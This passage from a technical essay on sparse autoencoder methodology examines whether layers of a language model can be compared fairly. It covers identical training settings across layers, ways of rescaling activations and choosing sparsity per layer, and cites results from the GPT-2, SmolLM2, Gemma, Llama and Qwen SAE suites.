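Once $H_l$ is known, $H_{l+1}$ adds no information about $Y$, so the two states together contain exactly $I(Y; H_l)$. Together they contain at least as much information about $Y$ as $H_{l+1}$ alone, so $I(Y; H_{l+1}) \le I(Y; H_l)$. This is the principle behind Alain and Bengio's remark about image classifiers. In standard language models, the invertibility result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the two sides are almost always equal.

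The inequality does not apply to a single token position, because the vector at position $t$ in layer $l+1$ depends on the vectors at all positions up to $t$ in layer $l$. Attention can therefore bring in information that the vector at $t$ did not contain. Suppose the first token of a prompt is a random 0 or 1 and the second is always a question mark. Before the first layer, the vector at the question mark holds no information about the digit. After an attention head copies the digit there, that vector holds one bit, which is the same amount that the vectors at all positions together held from the start.

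Cheng and colleagues and Doimo and colleagues both read the last token because it is the only position that can draw on the whole text. A probe there can improve with depth partly because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The average over positions can also gain information, since the average at one layer doesn't determine the average at the next. The first token attends only to itself, so the data processing inequality holds there and later layers can't add information.

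Much of this transfer probably happens early. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues scored how widely attention spreads over the preceding tokens, with higher scores meaning broader mixing. The score was above 0.7 in the early layers and dropped to between 0.3 and 0.4 once massive activations appeared. However, some heads in the middle and late layers still respond to particular prompts, so some information may reach the last token late. When probes are compared across layers at one position, their accuracy can therefore change because information has arrived or because its form has changed, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two.

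## The case for identical settings at every layer

Giving every layer's tool the same settings keeps the comparison controlled, even though activations change so much with depth. If only the layer changes, any difference in the results comes from the layer, from how well the fixed settings suit it, or from chance. A researcher who also changes the settings can't tell whether the layer or the tuning made the difference.

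Separate settings also make it easier for researchers to tune towards the result they expect. With only three candidate settings per layer, a 30-layer model has $3^{30}$, or about 200 trillion, possible combinations. A researcher who expects a peak in the middle layers can produce one without being dishonest, by continuing to tune the layers that look wrong and leaving alone the ones that look right. A single recipe replaces these 30 choices with one. That choice can still favour some layers, since a researcher might tune the recipe on layer 12, apply it everywhere and truthfully report identical settings.

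A uniform recipe is also easy to repeat. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released one SAE for each of the model's 12 layers. The model card, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, describes the whole recipe in five sentences. The recipe includes an L1 coefficient of 0.00008, a learning rate of 0.0004 and 300 million training tokens.

Bloom gave every SAE the same width, about 25,000 latents, so that statistics such as the number of dead latents (ones that never activate) would give some indication of how the distribution of latents changes with depth. In these SAEs, a fifth of the latents stayed dead at an early layer and none did at a later one, which may mean that the later layer has more distinct things to represent. The comparison would fail if the widths differed. Bloom learned this from a bug in the code meant to revive dead latents. Despite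 the bug, the later layers had few dead latents because the dictionaries were smaller than before.

This argument applies mostly to width. Bloom expected the learning rate, the L1 coefficient and the number of tokens to need tuning for another model or another part of the same model.

### The SmolLM2-135M suite

SmolLM2-135M is a small open language model with 30 layers and 576 coordinates in its residual stream. In July 2026 a developer who publishes as juiceb0xc0de released the *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, with one SAE per layer. Each has 18,432 latents and uses the TopK design with $k = 50$. All 30 share a learning rate of 0.0002, a batch size of 32,768 tokens, a random seed and an auxiliary loss that keeps latents from dying. The developer makes the broader claim that the SAEs are "directly comparable" because their settings are identical.

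The table gives results for eight of the layers. The token counts are the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

| Layer | Variance explained | Average active latents | Training steps | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 45.8 | 4,751 | 156 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 50.1 | 5,000 | 164 |
| 10 | 0.940 | 43.1 | 4,751 | 156 |
| 11 | 0.989 | 48.0 | 2,251 | 74 |
| 15 | 0.983 | 46.3 | 2,001 | 66 |
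| 20 | 0.967 | 46.2 | 2,251 | 74 |
| 26 | 0.911 | 46.5 | 3,501 | 115 |
| 29 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 3,251 | 107 |

Variance explained stays between 0.930 and 0.964 up to layer 10, jumps to 0.989 at layer 11, and then falls almost without interruption to 0.873 at layer 29. The unexplained fraction drops from 0.060 to 0.011 between layers 10 and 11, a factor of more than five.

Identical settings help explain a result like this because they rule out more careful tuning of layer 11 than layer 10 as the cause of the jump. The developer switched to a different type of GPU during the project, but that happened between layers 4 and 5. Massive activations are a plausible cause, although Delisle and Tan did not study SmolLM2.

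The average number of active latents varied across layers even though $k$ was fixed. Layer 11 had 11% more than layer 10, a difference that is probably too small to matter much. Layer 5 had 16% more than layer 10 but scored slightly lower.

### Unequal training under one stopping rule

The recipe allowed up to 15,000 steps but ended a run early once variance explained levelled off. No run exceeded 5,000 steps, and layer 11 received less than half as much training as layer 10. The developer warns that training of the SAEs for layers 27 to 29 stopped while their scores were still rising, and advises treating those scores as lower bounds.

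The same stopping rule can have different effects at different layers. For example, a rule might stop training when variance explained rises by less than 0.001 between checks. A gain of that size removes about 9% of the remaining error near layer 11's final score, but less than 1% near layer 29's. The rule would therefore stop layer 11 while its error was still falling quickly in relative terms, and keep training layer 29 for much smaller relative gains. Layers 11 to 15, which have the five highest scores in the suite, were among the earliest to stop. However, the actual rule also ended training too soon at layers 27 to 29, where scores were low.

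Training at layers 1 and 5 may have stopped for a different reason than at the other layers. Those two runs lasted exactly 5,000 steps, while every other run ended one step after a multiple of 250. This suggests that the training program checked for a plateau every 250 steps, and that these two runs hit a 5,000-step cap, which would contradict the stated limit of 15,000.

Early stopping can also cut short the learning rate schedule, which in this suite is a warmup followed by a decay. If the decay runs over the planned 15,000 steps, every SAE stopped within the first third of the schedule, and layer 10 got more than twice as far through it as layer 11. This could affect SAE quality, since *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) found that learning rate decay significantly improved its SAEs.

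Training every SAE on the same number of tokens avoids some of these problems. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, released in September 2026, trained each of 64 SAEs on 110 million tokens. But this equalises only the amount of training, so a layer whose SAE learns slowly will still be further from its best score when training ends. Identical settings can reasonably mean either the same stopping rule or the same number of tokens, and the two conflict whenever layers learn at different speeds.

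Unequal training can't explain the jump in the SmolLM2 suite, because layer 11 scored higher with less training. The decline after the jump doesn't depend on the three SAEs the developer flagged, since the score had already dropped to 0.911 by layer 26. The order of the last few layers is much less certain.

### Settings that depend on scale

A defender of uniform settings can reply that slow training reflects a property of the layer. If the same procedure takes longer to learn layer 10 than layer 11, layer 10 may have a more complicated structure. This reply is reasonable unless a change of units alone could produce the same difference.

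Neither $k$ nor the dictionary width needs to change with the scale of a layer's activations. If every activation at a layer is multiplied by a positive constant $c$, an SAE can match the change by multiplying its biases by $c$ and keeping its weights the same. Every latent and the reconstruction then become $c$ times as large, so the same $k$ latents are still the largest for each token and the FVU is unchanged.

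The effect of a fixed L1 coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying the activations by $c$ increases the squared error by a factor of $c^2$ but the penalty only by $c$, so $\lambda$ acts like $\lambda/c$. Doubling the activations, for example, halves the penalty's weight relative to the squared error.

Some newer SAEs are even more sensitive to scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent is active only if it exceeds a learned threshold. The penalty depends on the number of active latents instead of their total size. That number doesn't grow with $c$, so a fixed coefficient acts like $\lambda/c^2$. If the vectors near the output are about eight times as long as those near the input, as in GPT-2 XL, an L1 penalty is about an eighth as strong near the output as near the input, and a penalty on the number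 of active latents is less than a sixtieth as strong.

The right learning rate depends only partly on the scale of the activations under Adam, the optimiser that McDougall's team, He's team and Delisle and Tan all use. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, however large the gradient is. If the activations grow by a factor of $c$, the weights can stay the same and learn as before, but the biases must move $c$ times as far. At a learning rate of 0.0002, a bias that starts at zero can reach only about 1 after 5,000 steps, which may be ample at one layer and far too little at another.

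| Setting | How it acts when activations become $c$ times as long |
|---|---|
| Width, $k$, batch size, number of tokens | unchanged |
| Stopping threshold on variance explained | unchanged |
| L1 coefficient $\lambda$ | like $\lambda/c$ |
| Coefficient $\lambda$ on the number of active latents | like $\lambda/c^2$ |
| Fixed activation threshold $\theta$ | like $\theta/c$ |
| Learning rate $\eta$ with Adam | like $\eta$ for weights and $\eta/c$ for biases |

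The penalty on a probe's weights also depends on scale. The SmolLM2 suite avoids this problem better than Bloom's because it sets sparsity with $k$, which doesn't depend on scale, rather than with an L1 coefficient, which does. But the same $k$ may still not suit every layer equally well. Fifty latents may be plenty for a layer whose activations vary in few directions but too few for one whose activations vary in many.

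### Why other suites use one recipe

Using the same settings at every layer saves compute. He et al. trained 256 SAEs and transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B, covering four positions in each of 32 layers at two widths. Trying five learning rates for each would have required 1,280 training runs. They instead rescaled the activations "to ensure consistent hyperparameters" and used a learning rate of 0.0008 throughout.

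McDougall and colleagues used the same learning rate for every training run across five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained SAEs with targets of 10 and 100 active latents. They too rescaled the activations, because the raw norms can differ by several orders of magnitude and they wanted settings to transfer reliably between layers. Even with this uniform suite, they list comparing residual stream latents across layers as an open problem.

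*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a "unified training pipeline" that covers every layer of seven models. Within each group of SAEs, $k$ and the width are the same at all layers. To keep training stable, the Qwen team discarded activations with extreme norms, which came mostly from the first token in Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B. The earliest layers of Qwen3 8B have no massive activations. A single cut-off would therefore tend to keep first-token vectors there and remove them from most later layers, giving the layers slightly different training data.

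juiceb0xc0de trained *qwen3 0.6b SAE*, a suite for a 28-layer Qwen model, with the same settings at every layer. A scheduler steered each SAE towards 50 active latents. Variance explained rose from 0.739 at layer 1 to 0.996 at layer 2, an even larger jump than in SmolLM2. The developer was more cautious here, calling variance explained "a blunt ruler" and warning against comparing scores between model families without checking how the variance is distributed. The same caution applies to two layers of one model if their variance is distributed differently.

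Using the same recipe at every layer also makes a failed run easier to spot, because its results stand out from those of neighbouring layers. In that project, the developer renamed the online repository during training, which forced a restart, and a flaw in the restart left layer 17 far outside the expected range for sparsity and variance explained. If the developer had not known about the restart, however, the odd result could have been mistaken for a property of layer 17.

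### From the recipe to the layer

A suite of SAEs trained with identical settings directly supports claims about how those settings perform at each layer. In SmolLM2, for example, the SAE for layer 11 had a smaller relative reconstruction error than the one for layer 10. This kind of comparison may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of the released SAEs reconstructs its layer best.

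A claim about the layers themselves needs another premise. Let $S(l)$ be the score of the trained SAE at layer $l$, $S^*(l)$ the best score that any SAE with the same width and $k$ could reach there, and $g(l)$ the shortfall between them. Then

$$S(11) - S(10) = \left[S^*(11) - S^*(10)\right] - \left[g(11) - g(10)\right].$$

The observed difference reflects the layers only if the shortfalls differ by much less than the scores do, which identical settings don't guarantee.

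For the jump at layer 11, the premise is very likely true. Layers 10 and 11 differ in score by 0.049, and layer 10's total unexplained variance is only 0.060. For layer 10 to match layer 11, better training would have to remove more than four-fifths of its error. It would have to do the same for layers 6 to 9, which score about the same as layer 10. So the jump almost certainly reflects a real difference in how much variance 50 latents can explain, although that doesn't settle whether the SAE captures more of the layer's content.

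The premise is much weaker for layers 28 and 29. Their scores differ by 0.016, and both SAEs were still improving when training stopped. Scores for layers 12 to 15 differ by only 0.001 from one layer to the next. Each layer has only one seed, so we can't know whether a second run would put them in the same order.

Chance matters even more when researchers compare individual latents. In five models, Delisle and Tan found that SAEs trained on the same layer with identical settings but different seeds shared only 47% to 63% of their latents, counting two latents as shared if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. So if half the latents at one layer have no match at the next, chance in training may explain the whole mismatch. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs with different seeds at four depths, for one combination of width and sparsity, so researchers can measure how much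 two runs at the same layer differ before they compare layers.

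## The case for rescaling activations first

Using the same training settings at every layer makes more sense if the activations have the same magnitude at every layer. Researchers can rescale the activations before training to achieve this, and the teams behind most of the large SAE suites now do so in some form. Their methods equalize different quantities, and some discard information that the model uses.

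### How a fixed penalty weakens as activations grow

A fixed L1 coefficient $\lambda$ acts like $\lambda/s$ when activations become $s$ times as long, as the previous section explained. The loss of an SAE whose latents and reconstruction have grown by the same factor makes this explicit:

$$\|sx - s\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|sz\|_1 = s^2\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\|z\|_1\right).$$

The $s^2$ outside the brackets multiplies every candidate's loss equally, so it has no effect on which SAE is best.

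A small example shows what this does to L0. Suppose an activation has strength $a$ along the direction of one latent, and that direction has length 1. The loss for that latent is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at

$$z = \max\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

The penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every active latent and switches off any latent whose strength is below $\lambda/2$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and an activation has strengths 2 and 0.4 along two perpendicular directions. The first latent gets the value 1.5 and the second stays off, which leaves about 10% of the squared length unexplained. At a layer where activations are eight times as large, the strengths are 16 and 3.2. The latents get the values 15.5 and 2.7, which leaves only 0.2% unexplained. L0 has doubled, although both layers hold the same content in the same proportions.

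Growth in scale alone therefore predicts two changes together: SAEs at later layers should have more active latents and a lower relative error.

### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small

Bloom trained 12 SAEs with a single L1 coefficient for *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and they show the first change but not the second. In the table, layer 0 is the embedding and layer 1 is the output of the first block. The last column is the sum of the latents divided by L0.

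| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Sum of latents | Average active latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 98.4% | 41.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 97.0% | 75.0 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 94.9% | 108.6 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 57.3 | 93.1% | 138.1 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% | 198.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 91.1% | 215.1 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% | 270.1 | 4.6 |

Bloom credits Georg Lange with the idea that scale explains the rise in L0, because a fixed coefficient meant "effectively pushing less hard for sparsity in later layers". But lighter pressure should also have improved the reconstruction, and variance explained instead fell from 99.2% at layer 0 to 91.1% at layer 10, as Bloom also remarked. L0 also fell from 71 to 54 between layers 9 and 10, though scale alone would have raised it.

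Readers of the post raised a more basic problem, which is that the reconstruction loss may already have contained a correction for scale. One of them, who had tried to replicate the results, wrote that Bloom's training divided the squared error by the variance of the activations. Another quoted a line of the training code that divided it by the square root of the summed squares, which is the norm of the centred activation. These possibilities have very different consequences:

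| Reconstruction term | Growth when activations are $s$ times as long | A fixed $\lambda$ acts like |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $s^2$ | $\lambda/s$ |
| Squared error divided by the norm | $s$ | $\lambda$ |
| Squared error divided by the variance | none | $\lambda s$ |

Lange's explanation works only if the training loss used the plain squared error. If the loss divided that error by the norm, overall scale has no effect on sparsity. If it divided by the variance, the fixed coefficient penalized later layers more heavily, which should have lowered L0. The quoted line of code is more specific evidence than the other reader's description. If Bloom trained the released SAEs with that line, the rise in L0 can't come from overall scale.

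Longer activations alone would then have produced the same number of active latents with larger values. Instead, from layer 1 to layer 9 the number of active latents rose almost fivefold while their average value barely changed. This suggests that the layers really do arrange their content differently. In the accompanying training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom took the rising L0 as a possible reason to train larger SAEs on later layers, and suggested that those layers may contain more features. The drop in variance explained fits that account better than Lange's.

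Bloom's coefficient of 0.00008 is also hard to interpret without the code. According to the first reader, Bloom's loss averaged the squared error over GPT-2's 768 coordinates instead of summing it. In the summed form used above, the equivalent coefficient would be $768 \times 0.00008$, or about 0.06.

The post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* reports a case that fits the scale explanation more directly. It trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of every layer of GPT-2 small, with the same sparsity coefficient and a plain squared error throughout. L0 and the sum of the latents both differed greatly between layers, and the sum tended to be larger in layers whose inputs had larger norms. The post then capped every latent at 1 and rescaled the loss using the square of each layer's mean input norm. The correlation with input norm disappeared, but the sum of the latents still rose and then fell with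 depth. Because the new design changed the architecture as well as the scaling, and had only two runs, we can't tell how much the scaling contributed. The result suggests that some differences between layers remain after the overall size of the activations is accounted for.

### One number per layer

The simplest remedy is to divide every activation at a layer by the same number. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, did this for a suite of more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. They gave each layer a mean squared norm of 1:

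$$x' = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}}.$$

He and colleagues chose a mean norm of $\sqrt{d}$ for Llama Scope, where $d$ is the number of coordinates:

$$x' = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{x}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|}.$$

Like McDougall's team later, Lieberum and colleagues wanted settings to transfer between layers, especially the sparsity coefficient and the bandwidth. The threshold in a JumpReLU SAE is a sharp step with no useful gradient, so training estimates a gradient from the latents that fall in a narrow band around the threshold, and the bandwidth sets the width of that band. Lieberum and colleagues set both the bandwidth and the initial thresholds to 0.001 in every run. On raw activations, those values could be reasonable at one layer and far too small at another.

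Scale matters even more for their penalty, which counts active latents and so weakens relative to the reconstruction error with the square of the norm. In the one-latent example, activating a latent removes an error of $a^2$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss only if $a^2 > \lambda$.

Dividing the activations by a single number loses almost no information. FVU, directions and relative distances all stay the same. To use the trained SAE on raw activations, the researcher multiplies its biases and thresholds by the divisor and leaves the weights unchanged.

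The choice of target is mostly a convention. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, so an L1 coefficient must be 64 times as large under He et al.'s convention as under Lieberum et al.'s to have the same effect. Stevens's practical advice on training SAEs recommends $\sqrt{d}$ so that the same $k$ means the same thing for models of different sizes. But $k$ already works the same way at any scale, so any benefit for a TopK SAE must come from training, for example because its biases start closer to suitable values.

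How the researcher computes the average matters more. Suppose one token in 1,000 is 100 times as long as the rest. The mean norm is then 1.1 times the length of an ordinary token, but the square root of the mean squared norm is 3.3 times that length. The Gemma Scope formula uses the second average, so it would shrink ordinary tokens about three times as much at layers with such tokens as at layers without them. A large mean activation causes a similar problem. If the mean vector has length 3 and the activations typically vary around it by a distance of 1, nine-tenths of the mean squared norm comes from the mean. The decoder's bias can learn the mean, as Stevens points out, but the scaling factor still includes it.

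Both teams leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which removes much of the first problem in the models they studied. Delisle and Tan found that dropping the first position lowered the PC1 share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, dropping the first position lowered it only from 77% to 67%, but dropping all special tokens lowered it to 15%. The same step hardly helped in Pythia 1.4B, where the share went from 96% to 92%, or in Qwen2.5 7B, where it stayed above 99%. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, it helped only because the massive activations sat on the special start token. When Delisle and Tan ran the model without that token, dropping the first position left the share at 91%.

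### Equal size and unequal shape

Dividing by one number can't change how a layer's variance is distributed. Consider two layers whose activations vary in 100 directions. In layer A, the variance is 1 in every direction. Layer B is the same except for one direction with a variance of 6,301, which makes its total variance 64 times that of A. Dividing B's activations by 8 makes the totals equal:

| | Layer A | Layer B, raw | Layer B, divided by 8 |
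|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the top direction | 1 | 6,301 | 98.5 |
| Variance in each of the other 99 | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Total variance | 100 | 6,400 | 100 |
| PC1 share | 1% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

After rescaling, an SAE can still explain 98.5% of the variance in layer B by reconstructing a single direction, but only 1% in layer A.

The rescaling also makes the other 99 directions harder to compare. In the raw activations, they had the same variance in both layers, so a fixed $\lambda$ had the same effect on them. After rescaling, a typical strength along one of them is 1 in layer A and 0.125 in layer B. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty reduces each active latent by 0.1, which is 10% of a typical latent's value in layer A and 80% in layer B.

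Rescaling by one number removes the artefact if every direction has grown by the same factor, but if a single direction is responsible for the growth, it creates a new artefact in all the others. Real layers can resemble the second case. In Pythia 160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) held 10% of the variance after the first block and 93% after the fifth. After both layers are scaled to the same total variance, the content outside PC1 has about 90% of it at the earlier layer and 7% at the later one. That content is then typically about 3.7 times weaker at the later layer, and a fixed L1 coefficient affects it about 3.7 times as strongly. In randomly initialised copies of the model, PC1's share stayed between about 4% and 5% at every layer, so training produced this difference in shape.

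### One number per token

A researcher can instead divide each activation by its own length:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\|x - \mu\|},$$

where $\mu$ is the layer's mean activation. Gao and colleagues scale activations to unit length in this way, except that they subtract each vector's own average over its coordinates. Every token then has the same weight in the squared error, however long it was. If one token in 1,000 was massive, it now contributes a thousandth of the total squared length. A direction can still dominate if most ordinary tokens vary along it.

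The main argument for rescaling activations first is that the model does something similar itself, because its normalisation discards the length of the residual stream before each block reads it. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a problem with SAEs that keep the length. The encoder scores each latent by an inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the latent's direction multiplied by both of their lengths. An activation ten times as long gets scores ten times as large for every latent, apart from the biases. BatchTopK SAEs keep the highest scores in a whole batch instead of a fixed number per token, so tokens with long activations take up latents that other tokens could have used. The paper replaces the inner product with a learned blend of cosine and length. Training could have returned to the ordinary inner product but never did, which is good evidence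 that the ordinary score gives length too much weight.

Normalising each token can make an SAE worse at reconstructing the raw activation. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with and without normalisation, then restored the vectors' original lengths before measuring the error. The results hardly changed in GPT-2 and Pythia 1.4B. In Qwen2.5 7B, a version that also subtracts each vector's mean over its coordinates raised the fraction of variance unexplained outside PC1 from 0.32 to 0.47, and the model's loss with the reconstruction inserted from 2.50 to 2.66.

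The massive tokens probably explain the increase. During training, a 1% error on a massive token counts as much as a 1% error on an ordinary one, but after the researcher restores the original lengths, the error on the massive token can be a hundred times as large. The same dictionary can also score quite differently before and after this step.

### One number per coordinate

Standardisation treats each coordinate separately. It subtracts the coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

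$$x'_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation mostly when training probes, where doing so also makes a penalty on the weights apply equally to all coordinates. This suits massive activations in one respect, since they occur in only a few coordinates, but it also shrinks every other value in those coordinates. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a value of 2,000 in some coordinate and the others have values around 1. The standard deviation is about 63, so the massive value becomes 32 and a difference of 1 between two ordinary tokens becomes 0.016. Whatever the ordinary tokens encoded in that coordinate then has almost no effect on the penalty or the squared error.

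Standardisation also leaves correlations unchanged. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.98, standardising gives each a variance of 1, but the direction in which they rise together still holds 99% of their combined variance. Two layers can therefore have the same variance in every coordinate and still have very different PC1 shares.

### Whitening

Whitening removes the correlations as well. The researcher finds the layer's principal components, rotates the activations to line up with them, and divides by the standard deviation along each one. If the columns of $E$ are the components and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances, then

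$$x' = D^{-1/2}E^{\top}(x - \mu).$$

After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1, so the PC1 share is $1/d$ at every layer, and layers A and B in the example above no longer differ in variance. Whitening also amplifies directions that hardly varied to the same level as the rest, and some of these may be mostly noise.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on one layer each of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Average variance explained fell by about 5%, from 0.837 to 0.794 for TopK SAEs and from 0.813 to 0.772 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. However, the accuracy of probes that used a single latent rose from about 75% to 81% for both types. Two measures of how cleanly the latents separate concepts also improved with the L1 penalty, but not significantly with TopK. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that variance explained may have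 fallen because the SAEs used latents to represent noisy directions.

These experiments show that whitening helps within a layer, but not that it makes layers comparable. With an L1 penalty, their version of whitening would make the scale problem worse. They apply the penalty to latents in the whitened space but compute the error after converting the reconstruction back to raw units. If another layer's activations are $s$ times as long, whitening removes that factor from the latents, so the penalty stays the same while the error grows by a factor of $s^2$. A fixed coefficient $\lambda$ then acts like $\lambda/s^2$. With eightfold growth, it would be a sixty-fourth as strong, compared with an eighth without whitening. Dividing the error by the layer's total variance would solve this.

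Whitening also has its own setting, a small constant $\epsilon$ added to every variance so that the weakest directions aren't scaled up too much. Delisle and Tan set it to a ten-thousandth of the largest variance. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average direction outside PC1 has less than a millionth of the total variance, far below that constant. Their whitening therefore shrank PC1 and left most other directions in roughly their original proportions. It reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, about as much as removing PC1 did, but more than doubled the total error. At a layer without a dominant direction, the same rule for $\epsilon$ would have whitened nearly every direction. The same formula can therefore have a different effect at each layer, just as a single $\lambda$ can.

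### Leaving out the longest tokens

The last scheme doesn't rescale anything. The researcher sets a cut-off $\tau$, usually relative to the median norm, and keeps an activation only if

$$\|x\| \le \tau \cdot \text{median}\,\|x\|.$$

The Qwen team filtered the training data for *Qwen-Scope* by norm but did not publish the cut-off, so Delisle and Tan tried three values on Qwen3 8B. The results depended on the layer:

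| Layer | PC1 share, all tokens | Cut-off of 5 or 10 times the median | Cut-off of 20 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.7% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 18 | 99.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 30 | 75.0% | 7.9–8.0% | 74.9% |

Wherever the filter worked, it removed about 0.8% of the tokens, or one per 128-token passage, as expected if only the first token was over the limit. At layer 30, the longest activation vectors were between 10 and 20 times the median length, so the loosest cut-off removed none. Because the vectors for ordinary tokens usually get longer near the output, a cut-off checked only at a middle layer may remove nothing at a late one.

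When filtering works, it changes the shape of the variance far more than dividing by one number does, and it leaves the ordinary tokens untouched. But the SAE never learns to handle the tokens that were removed. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on filtered activations and tested them on all tokens. In GPT-2, the total FVU was 3.5, far worse than guessing the mean, and the model's loss rose to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE trained on all tokens. On ordinary tokens alone, the filtered SAE did slightly better than the standard SAE in GPT-2 but clearly worse in Qwen2.5 7B, where its error outside PC1 was 0.34 instead of 0.28.

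### What each scheme keeps

The table sets out the five schemes with examples of their use.

| Divide or filter by | What becomes equal at every layer | What is lost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per layer | average size | nothing that one stored number can't restore | Lieberum and colleagues; He and colleagues; McDougall and colleagues |
| One number per token | length of every activation | differences in length between tokens | Gao and colleagues |
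| One number per coordinate | variance of every coordinate | relative size of the coordinates | *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (probes) |
| Whitening | variance in every direction | the difference between strong and weak directions | Sarawatula and Klindt |
| A cut-off on the norm | the longest token allowed, relative to the median | the filtered tokens | *Qwen-Scope* |

Rescaling each layer's activations by a single number is a sensible default for sparse dictionaries, because it fixes the most predictable artefact and is easy to reverse. Crosscoders also need it because they use a single squared error across several layers. But rescaling is enough for a fair comparison only if the layers also distribute their variance similarly across directions. Researchers can check this by reporting the first principal component's share of variance alongside the scaling factor, using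 the training tokens.

Rescaling within a suite doesn't make different suites comparable either. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, lists other differences between suites. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK, while both Gemma Scope suites use JumpReLU. The training text is public for Llama Scope and proprietary for the other three.

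### When the length has to go back

Some uses of an SAE don't require the original length of the activations. For example, a researcher can list the texts that activate a latent, or compare the directions of two latents by their cosine.

Anyone who inserts a reconstruction into the model needs to restore the activation's original length first. The next block normalises its input, so a wrong length would barely affect what it computes, but it adds its output to the unnormalised stream. If the inserted vector is too short, that output changes the stream's direction too much, and every later layer receives the wrong mixture. If the activations were rescaled by one number per layer, the researcher can build the correction into the SAE, but rescaling by one number per token means each reconstruction needs the length of its original activation. Delisle and Tan count that length as an extra coefficient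 beside the 64 active latents, because the SAE didn't have to learn it. Tokens that a filter excluded should pass through unchanged, since the model relies on their massive values.

A transcoder needs separate corrections for its input and output. He et al. multiply the inputs by $S_{\text{in}}$ and the outputs by $S_{\text{out}}$ during training. Afterwards, they multiply the decoder's weights by $S_{\text{in}}/S_{\text{out}}$, divide the encoder's biases by $S_{\text{in}}$, and divide the decoder's biases by $S_{\text{out}}$. Their transcoders take the stream as input after the model has normalised it, so scale changes with depth mostly on the output side.

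Steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the stream to change the model's behaviour, also depends on the stream's raw length. The Qwen team write it as $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. A push of 10 at right angles to the stream turns a vector of length 10 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 80 by only 7. A researcher who uses the same $\alpha$ at every layer could easily conclude that steering works best in the early layers, when the later ones received a weaker push relative to their length. Scaling $\alpha$ with each layer's typical norm gives every layer a push of the same relative size.

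## The case for setting sparsity and width layer by layer

Rescaling can equalize the size of activations across layers, but not the number of features they combine. If one layer combines 50 features on a typical token and another combines 300, a shared L0 of 100 active latents is too high for the first and too low for the second. Researchers who take this view want to choose L0, and ideally the dictionary width, separately for each layer. Their argument assumes that a wrong L0 damages the latents and that the right L0 differs between layers. There is strong evidence for the first assumption but mixed evidence for the second.

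### Why a wrong L0 produces wrong latents

Papers on SAEs usually present L0 as one side of a trade-off, in which more active latents give a better reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 also has a correct value, the "true L0", which is the average number of features actually present. When L0 is below this value, training can lower the reconstruction error by learning directions that match no single feature.

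A small example from their proof shows how this happens. Two perpendicular features each have strength 1. The first occurs alone on 40% of tokens, both occur together on another 40%, and the rest contain neither. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one per token. With one latent for each feature, it misses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent instead mixes the first and second features in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, the error is 0.31 on tokens with the first feature alone and 0.08 on tokens with both, for an average of 0.15 across all tokens. A dictionary with one latent for the first feature and another for the sum of the two would have no error.

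The general argument uses a very slight tilt. Let latent $i$ point along $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$, where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are perpendicular feature directions with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$. On tokens that contain both features but activate only latent $i$, the squared error in these two directions is

$$E(\varepsilon) = \frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

The slope of the error at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $-2 m_i m_j$, so a slight tilt lowers the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ on all other tokens, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local optimum if some tokens contain more features than the SAE can activate.

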